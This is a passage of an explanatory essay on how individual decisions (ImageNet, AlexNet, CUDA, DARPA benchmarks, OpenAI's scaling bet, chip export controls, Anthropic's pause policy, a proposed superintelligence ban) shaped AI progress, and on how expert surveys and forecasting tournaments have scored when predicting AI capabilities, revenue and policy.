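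A forecaster can still roughly estimate how long an advance would have been delayed without a particular decision by asking who else was working on the same problem, what they lacked, and how soon they would have got it. The estimate is a range, often a wide one.

### Three bets behind the deep learning boom

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. It learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. By 2008 many researchers had abandoned the approach, but in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon switched to deep learning. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits three people who persisted despite widespread doubt: Fei-Fei Li, Geoffrey Hinton and Jensen Huang.

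Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began work in 2007 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of almost every kind of object. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Her team calculated that students would need more than 18 years to label the images. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a new online marketplace for small tasks, cut this to two years. ImageNet came out in 2009 with 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Few people noticed, so Li turned part of it into a yearly contest.

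Hardly anyone could have afforded to build ImageNet until Mechanical Turk lowered the cost enough for many well-funded laboratories. In 2008 a team at MIT published 80 million tiny images from search engines without checking the labels, and Hinton's group in Toronto paid students to label a small part of them. Google had the images and the money, and from 2011 it also had a deep learning group. But most researchers didn't believe that so much data would help. Without Li, a comparable dataset would plausibly have arrived one to four years later.

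Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s. In 1986 he and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, a method for calculating how to adjust each connection in a network, which others had already discovered. Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton, used it to build a system that at one point read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. Neural networks then did badly on larger images, and interest faded again. Hinton carried on, and in 2012 his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever trained AlexNet for the ImageNet competition. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 85% of the images, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner.

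At least two other groups were close, including Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Switzerland. His *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describes a 2011 contest to recognise traffic signs, in which his group's networks had an error rate of 0.56%, half that of the people tested and a sixth that of the best method without neural networks. In an earlier round, the group's error rate was 1.02%, just ahead of the 1.03% for LeCun's group. Another of his histories, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), reports that his team had won eight contests since 2009. Schmidhuber has an interest in claiming credit, but contest results are good evidence that Hinton's group wasn't alone. Traffic signs are much easier to recognise than the images in ImageNet, though, and no team had entered a deep network in ImageNet's first two contests. If Hinton's students hadn't entered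 the third, someone else would probably have had a similar result within six months to two years.

The delay would be much harder to estimate if Hinton had left the field in the 1980s. LeCun might have worked on something else, and fewer students would have learned the methods. Schmidhuber's group depended less on Hinton, so neural networks would probably have survived, but the delay could have been anything from a year to a decade.

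Huang runs Nvidia, which makes graphics chips for video games. In 2006 it announced CUDA, software that lets programmers use those chips for other calculations. Huang was thinking of uses such as weather simulation. Nvidia spent billions on CUDA. Its share price fell 70% by the end of 2008, a year when most shares fell, and CUDA downloads declined for three years after 2009. Hinton told Nvidia that he had recommended its cards to a thousand researchers and asked for a free one, but the company refused. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained AlexNet on two Nvidia gaming cards, hundreds of times faster than they could have on an ordinary processor.

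Researchers had already run neural networks on graphics chips in 2004 and 2006, according to papers cited in *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). CUDA made this much easier, but a rival standard, OpenCL, appeared in 2009. Without CUDA, such work might have been delayed by one to three years.

Without suitable graphics chips, a university group would have had to wait 13 years for ordinary processors to make up a 100-fold difference in speed, assuming they doubled in speed every two years. A rich company could have bought more ordinary processors instead. In 2012 Google trained a network to recognise cats on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. Other researchers repeated the task a year later with two such cores and four graphics chips.

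If all three bets had failed, the total delay would have been closer to the longest of the three delays than to their sum, because other people could have worked on data, methods and chips at the same time. Researchers might also have made up part of the delay. Gamers would have kept buying better graphics chips, so researchers who started in 2015 would have had faster machines than Krizhevsky did and could have caught up quickly. But chips designed specifically for neural networks would have come later.

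### Would more computing power have been enough?

AlexNet contained few new ideas. It closely resembled networks that LeCun had built decades earlier, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 version. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that deep learning won because it gained more than other methods from large datasets and faster chips, rather than because of an intellectual advance. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued more broadly in 2019 that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

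If this is right, cheaper computing largely determined when neural networks succeeded, and individuals moved the date by only a few years. The estimates above fit this view fairly well. But computing power grew faster for some kinds of calculation than for others, depending on which chips companies chose to make.

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Ordinary processors work through instructions in sequence and pass data to and from memory through a narrow channel. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which is much faster on a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Researchers pointed this out in the early 1980s. But most specialized AI computers of the time were built for the dominant approach, programs that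 followed logical rules, and the few chips for neural networks had no mass market to fund improvements. Hooker calls the period that followed "the lost decades". It ended only when researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips made for video games.

Sutton and Hooker could agree that neural networks had to wait for suitable chips, but they would disagree about whether those chips were bound to come. By the mid-2000s their arrival was likely, because games had created a large market for them and chipmakers were struggling to make single processors much faster. There was more room for choice in the 1980s. If a government had paid for neural-network chips then, some progress might have come sooner, though without the internet researchers would have had few images to train on.

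The same problem may affect research today. Capsule networks, designed to recognise objects from different angles, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimised for standard networks. When Hooker wrote, developing a new chip took two to three years and cost $30–80 million, so few people would build one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that text diffusion, an alternative to today's standard language models, may lack efficient hardware. Neither example shows that the neglected method would have been better, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to model what would have happened otherwise.

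*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware by writing software for new kinds of chip before they are common, which creates a market for them. This probably works best for modest changes. According to Hooker, a chip is worth making only if its use lasts more than three years, which favours methods companies already rely on.

### How funders chose what counted as progress

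Koch and Peterson trace the narrowing of AI research to a decision by DARPA, the US military's research agency. By the mid-1980s AI researchers had promised far more than they had delivered, and funders wanted evidence of progress. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, proposed a contest in which each team would run its program on data that was new to it. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Researchers call such a standard test a benchmark.

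The first contest, in 1987, was in speech recognition. A statistical program narrowly beat one that followed hand-written rules, and the next year, with five more teams, the statistical approach won easily. Linguists had dismissed that approach as "dumb engineering". The contests settled a dispute that years of theoretical argument had not, and other branches of AI went on to hold many like them, including ImageNet's.

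Researchers had also valued programs that people could understand, or that learned from few examples. Papers once often plotted a program's accuracy against the amount of data it needed. Later papers mostly used tables that ranked programs by accuracy alone. Once deep learning led those tables, the safest way to get published was to make a small improvement to deep learning. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates from 1993 to 2018 and found that work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while work on other methods stayed flat even as the field grew rapidly.

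Benchmarks can't be the only cause, because the field stayed varied for 25 years after the first contest. During that time several families of methods had similar accuracy, and different ones were popular at different times. Koch and Peterson accept that the narrowing also required large datasets, graphics chips and money from companies such as Google and Facebook. DARPA's choice mattered because it set the criteria for winning. If the contests had also penalised programs for using a lot of data or electricity, very large networks would have had less of an advantage.

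Koch and Peterson also think that benchmarks sped up AI research by giving researchers quick, clear feedback. If so, a funder's decision changed the rate of progress as well as its direction. But benchmarks spread while computers were improving, and there is no separate AI field that went without them to compare against, so nobody can tell how much of the speedup benchmarks caused.

### The bet on scaling

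In January 2020 OpenAI's researchers published their scaling laws, and in May they presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. The company was betting that such models would keep improving as they grew.

Google's researchers had supplied two of GPT-3's main ingredients. In 2013 they showed that a network could learn useful patterns from unlabelled text by predicting words, and in 2017 they introduced the transformer, the design GPT-3 is based on. Other companies were also building larger models. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, a model from Nvidia had 8.3 billion later that year, and one from Microsoft had 17 billion in February 2020. The largest model grew about elevenfold in a year. At that rate, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in January 2021, only eight months after OpenAI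 did.

Eight months is probably too short, because Nvidia and Microsoft were partly following OpenAI. Other companies also had reasons to hesitate. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $12 million or more, and Hooker pointed out in 2020 that nearly doubling the size of one image-recognition network raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points. Google earned most of its money from search advertising, so it might have used language models mainly to improve search.

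Scaling suits large companies. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. Executives at several companies would have found that argument attractive. A few months after GPT-3's release, Hooker wrote that several major laboratories were already betting on scaling.

Without OpenAI, the bet on scaling would plausibly have come eight months to three years later. OpenAI may have had a larger effect on what companies built than on this timing. It sold access to a general-purpose model and later turned one into a chatbot, and a company with an existing business to protect might have done neither.

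### Chip export controls

Forecasters can't yet see the long-term results of recent decisions, but they can ask which model input each decision would change. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which reduces the computing power available to Chinese developers. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule aimed at companies that use such chips remotely through data centres in other countries, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

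If software progress depends on compute as it does in METR's simpler model, halving a developer's compute would at first slow its software progress by 38%. The effect would be smaller for a developer that can copy published methods or train its models on the answers of American ones. The United States is also trying to limit this kind of training, called distillation.

It is uncertain how much the rules have reduced China's compute. Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). But *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is about a million chips. A forecaster who assumed that the rules had kept these chips out would have greatly underestimated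 China's computing power.

The controls also give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips, according to experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026). Suppose that half of the computing power China adds each year comes from imports, and that both halves would grow by 40% a year without controls. If the controls stop all imports but the extra demand raises domestic growth to 60% a year, China adds less computing power each year than it otherwise would for about five years, and more after that. If domestic growth rises to 80%, the shortfall lasts less than three years. Whether a forecast shows the controls slowing Chinese AI therefore depends partly on how many years it covers.

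The American broadcaster CNBC has reported that the gap between leading American and Chinese models could widen through 2027, according to Tao. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares looser controls with strict enforcement and describes a middle course as more likely. These are forecasts. To measure the controls' effect on capability, researchers would need to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, and how quickly China would have improved its own chips in that case.

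### Anthropic's pause commitment

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the development and release of its models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It withdrew this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed the policy's capability thresholds, and that governments had been slow to act. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

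In a model of AI progress, a pause would interrupt the growth of one company's compute and research. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old commitment to pause had an exception, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

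If Anthropic contributes a quarter of the field's progress, a six-month pause by the company would set the field back by a month and a half. If the old policy gave a 10% chance of such a pause, the expected delay would be about five days, so withdrawing the commitment would barely change a capability forecast. The effect could be much larger if a pause would have persuaded governments or rivals to act, which Williams and Freund consider possible.

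Nobody can measure this from past pauses because, according to the policy itself, no developer has yet paused while others continued. The old policy's influence on safeguards is easier to see. By Anthropic's own account, it led the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Those two companies might have written such policies anyway.

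A forecaster also shouldn't treat a voluntary policy as fixed. Anthropic had published eight versions of this one by the end of May 2026, less than three years after the first.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence. The act defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules.

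The pause would cover AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about twice that much compute. But a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a training run just under the limit in September 2026 would be equivalent to a March 2023 run with 23 times GPT-4's compute. The figure would be lower if some improvements work only in larger runs.

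The bill would also forbid any system with a "precursor" to superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, points out that the sponsors say today's models can already automate such research, so the bill would seem to ban systems in use now. In November, Casar called for a law against recursive self-improvement alone.

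Forecasters who use different models would disagree about which provision matters more. In METR's simpler model, most of the growth in research output comes from compute, so the limit on compute would have a much larger effect. In the AI Futures Model, AI's research skill drives the final stage of progress, and a ban on automated research could prevent that stage.

Congress has not passed the bill, so it could have affected AI development only if companies changed their plans in anticipation. Nobody appears to have measured whether they did. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors presented it, and opponents of such restrictions argued that China would continue developing AI regardless. Casar thinks the narrower version could win some Republican votes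 in the next Congress. A model of AI research can estimate the effects of either law, but estimating the chance that one passes requires political judgement.

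## How expert surveys and forecasting tournaments have scored on AI

A growth model can't predict whether Congress will pass a law or a company will cut its budget, but a person can consider such possibilities when forecasting. If this judgement helps, experts and practised forecasters should predict AI more accurately than a trend line does. Researchers can now check this, because the dates for enough of their forecasts have passed.

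### Scoring a probability

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects. Some participants were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

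Forecasters in one tournament predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

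The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Here the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts scored (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no AI had succeeded, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007.

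Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance and reports 20% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Reporting either 0% or 40% would worsen it to 0.20.

### Capability forecasts

The tournament's participants also underestimated language models on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, respectively, to the results that models achieved, and superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%.

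AI researchers made a much larger error about mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

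The previous survey had been slightly closer. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. For the same kind of problem, the researchers' forecast was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. AI improved quickly over the following year, yet the next survey's forecast date was about four years later. Different people may have answered the two surveys, so the change doesn't show that anyone became more sceptical.

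The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median expert's forecast for 2027 was 10%, which gives a Brier score of 0.81 if the Navier–Stokes solution is correct. Todd, who is on the panel, gave 7%.

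Todd's scorecard compares several other forecasts with events up to October 2026. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Most of the panel expected a lower score. The best score was 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached three hours in April.

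The panel's own reports support Todd's conclusion. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Todd puts the score at the end of 2025 at 53%, possibly because the benchmark's problems change over time. Either figure is well above the forecast for 2026. But a reader of the institute's report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the 2026 forecast amounted to about two.

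Forecasts for one year ahead were more accurate. AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the result, which should be about 80% if the ranges are well calibrated.

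| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
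| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average. This is good calibration, though everyone was predicting the same five results, and only about 130 to 150 people gave ranges for each benchmark.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this is less impressive than it looks because two errors largely cancelled. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24% in the company's own tests when the previous record was 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3 had already passed the median end-of-2025 forecast made before the announcement. Those earlier forecasts turned out about 30 points too low, while the ones made after the announcement were about 10 points too high.

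Of the 13 capability forecasts described here (counting the Millennium Prize question once, and as solved), ten were too low, two were almost exactly right, and one, for SWE-bench Verified, was too high. This count exaggerates how one-sided the errors are because it was made before all the forecasts' end dates had passed. A forecast for December can be proved too low in April if AI has already reached the predicted level, but it can't be proved too high until December because AI could still catch up.

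The forecasts for the tournament's three language benchmarks and AI Digest's five questions don't have this problem, because each was for a fixed date that has passed. Five of those eight forecasts were too low, two were right and one was too high. Forecasts of capability that missed were mostly too low, but this tendency was weaker among the AI Digest respondents, who already expected fast progress.

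The heads of AI companies, by contrast, tended to predict progress too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead took between six and 18 months.

### Judgement against simple rules

Across all 38 tournament questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. But the typical participant did no better than someone would have by assuming that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue.

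The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation. A median helps because some forecasts are too high and others too low. It can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

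Participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Carbon capture earns little without subsidies or voluntary buyers, so the carbon capture forecasts depended more on other people's decisions than the benchmark forecasts did.

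A good short-range record also doesn't help identify whose long-range forecasts to trust. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of risks by 2100. Among the AI Digest respondents, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later.

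*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that even professional forecasters' advantage over AI systems is now too small to be statistically significant.

### Revenue, use and jobs

Forecasters were further off on AI companies' revenue than on most benchmarks. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and the actual figure was 1.9 times their median forecast.

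Almost half of this error came from old data. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from the survey's starting figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold.

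Later forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies, however, may turn out to be too high.

Adoption at work also grew faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%.

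By contrast, most forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there haven't been any. The forecasters deserve some credit, because several company leaders were predicting rapid disruption. But national output and employment usually change slowly, so someone who knew nothing about AI would probably have made the same forecast.

### Predicting companies, governments and the public

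*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combined technical and political predictions in one detailed scenario, so its record can be used to compare the two. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

Members of the AI Futures Project have graded the scenario themselves. For each measure, they estimate how fast real progress is compared with the scenario. If progress that takes six months in the scenario takes eight in reality, the pace is 75%.

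In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated overall progress at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, giving equal weight to each category of prediction. A simple average of the 15 predictions is higher, at 75%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

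Individual technical predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual model reached only 74.5%. The leading company's annualised revenue in the scenario reached $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion.

The scenario's largest error was predicting a substantial rise in public attention to AI. No rise has appeared in the survey that AI Futures Project chose as its measure, though the group suspects that a different measure would have shown one. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026 and give high priority to acquiring computing power. The group knows of no sign that this has happened. But the scenario was nearly right about the technical gap, predicting that China would be about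 six months behind the best American models when the actual gap was about seven.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted human-level AI by 2027. A review of the essay two years later judged three of its main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and the rest unresolved. The wrong prediction was that open-source models, which anyone can download, would decline. That depended largely on whether companies kept releasing them.

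Some AI Digest forecasts were worse because respondents tried to predict companies' decisions. Many expected low published scores on Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to advertise a model's hacking ability, but companies published high scores. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI raised three, including the rating for chemical and biological weapons, an increase the median respondent had given a 30% chance. It dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so that question was never resolved.

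These results only weakly support the idea that technical quantities are easier to forecast than political ones. The forecast for public concern was too high by a factor of three, a larger proportional error than any on the AI Digest benchmarks. But the forecast date for solving a Millennium Prize problem seems to have been wrong by 28 years, and the results include too few political questions for a proper comparison.

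Forecasters mostly expected too little change in what AI could do and too much change in how the public and governments would respond. Someone who assumed that AI would keep improving at its recent pace and that politics would stay much the same would have avoided most of these errors, but would have missed the chip export controls of 2022. The assumption about politics holds only until a government acts, so forecasters can't use it to predict the decisions that matter most.

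In November 2026 the members of the AI Futures Project changed their forecasts sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. On this one measure, that was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's AI Futures Model had put the chance of such a speedup below 4%. All the members now think that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

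It is too early to count that 4% as a mistake. METR attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but would not be surprised if overall progress were between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI's contribution would be a speedup of only about 1.2 times. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) adds that faster AI research at one company doesn't show that AI will soon surpass experts in every other field, where data may be much harder to collect.

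### Why capability forecasts were too low

Todd's main explanation is that forecasters expected progress to return to an older, slower trend. The acceleration that began in 2024 still looked uncertain a year later. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in August that METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt called this somewhat but not much faster than before.

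Over the 16 months to the end of 2026, doubling every 210 days would multiply the horizon by five, and doubling every 135 days would multiply it by 12. A forecaster who couldn't tell which trend would hold might reasonably expect about eightfold growth, which would be too low by a factor of 1.6 if the faster trend continued and too high by the same factor if the slower one returned. Todd made many forecasts this way, about halfway between the two trends, and they were too low partly through bad luck, because progress stayed on the faster trend.

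Todd also blames a misreading of benchmark scores. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every year, it reaches 4% after one year and 32% after four. Someone who sees the first rise and expects another two points each year will predict only 10% after four years.

This mistake matters most when scores are low, and it can't explain all of the error on FrontierMath. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3 scored about 19% and the best model at the end of 2025 scored 41%. Another gain of 22 points would give 63% at the end of 2026. We can allow for the ceiling at 100% by extrapolating the ratio of solved to unsolved problems instead. That ratio tripled, from 0.23 to 0.69, and tripling it again gives a score of 67%. Both estimates are far below the 94% that AI reached by September. Progress must also have sped up, unless the last problems were easier for AI than their difficulty for people suggested.

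The surprises also weren't independent, because language models' general progress affected all four. In the tournament, superforecasters gave the results on the four AI questions probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be the product, about 1 in 32,000, and the superforecasters would almost certainly have been badly calibrated. If the results were as closely linked as these probabilities allow, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The actual chance is somewhere between the two, so the four misses are much weaker evidence of bad calibration than four independent misses would be.

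Most of the later surveys cover the same acceleration, so they add fewer new tests than there are surveys. They also don't show that experts always underestimate AI. In the mid-1980s, researchers promised far more than they delivered, and if progress slowed in 2027, people who had learned to raise their forecasts would overestimate it too.

### How the wording affects the answer

Some survey results depend so heavily on wording that they are hard to score. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 69 years earlier than the one for the full automation of labour, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Sarma and colleagues also warn that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field.

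The effect can be even larger for small probabilities. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike.

Critics objected to one LEAP question that described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked which would best match reality. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs and household robots that could load a dishwasher, so someone who expected less had no better option. The institute's researchers replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and they agreed to add that qualification to their results.

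The more serious problem was that respondents had to predict what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than the probability of each scenario. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A predicted vote share is different from a probability. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

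Suppose an expert's answer of 23% is an average over the possible outcomes. The expert might be certain that exactly 23% of panellists will choose rapid progress, and so see no chance of a majority for it. Or the expert might see a 46% chance that just over half will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will. Both beliefs produce the same answer of 23%, so we can't tell from the survey which one the expert holds. After the criticism, in which titotal played an important part, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

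LEAP's questions about benchmark scores and hours of work don't have this flaw, so the correction leaves its record on capability intact.

### Technologists and economists

LEAP's early surveys found little evidence for the common assumption that economists doubt AI will improve quickly and technologists expect it to. Of the institute's 408 comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 32 showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. Forecasts varied much more within each profession than between professions.

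In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but annual GDP growth of only 2.5%, compared with typical official and private medium-term forecasts of 2.0%. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the economy came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from different beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

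For example, suppose two people both see a 20% chance of very capable AI and expect 2% growth without it. If one expects 3% growth with it and the other 10%, their average forecasts are 2.2% and 3.6%. Now suppose they agree that growth with such AI would be 5%, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their average forecasts are then 2.3% and 2.9%, much closer together. Benchmark news could settle a disagreement about how likely such AI is, but would hardly affect one about how fast the economy would grow with it.

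This helps explain why technologists and economists remain far apart even as AI progress surprises both. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Technologists can point out that AI capability and revenue grew faster than most people expected, and economists that AI has not yet changed GDP or employment much. Both are correct, but this evidence doesn't show what happens to growth once AI can do most work.

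In a long-running survey of professional forecasters, the median forecast for American productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3% a year in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026 (Kishor, *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*). Over a decade, the difference adds about 5% to output per hour. Nobody can fully score the 2026 forecast until 2036, so it will be of little help to a government deciding now how to prepare for AI.

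## Forecasts that depend on a stated decision

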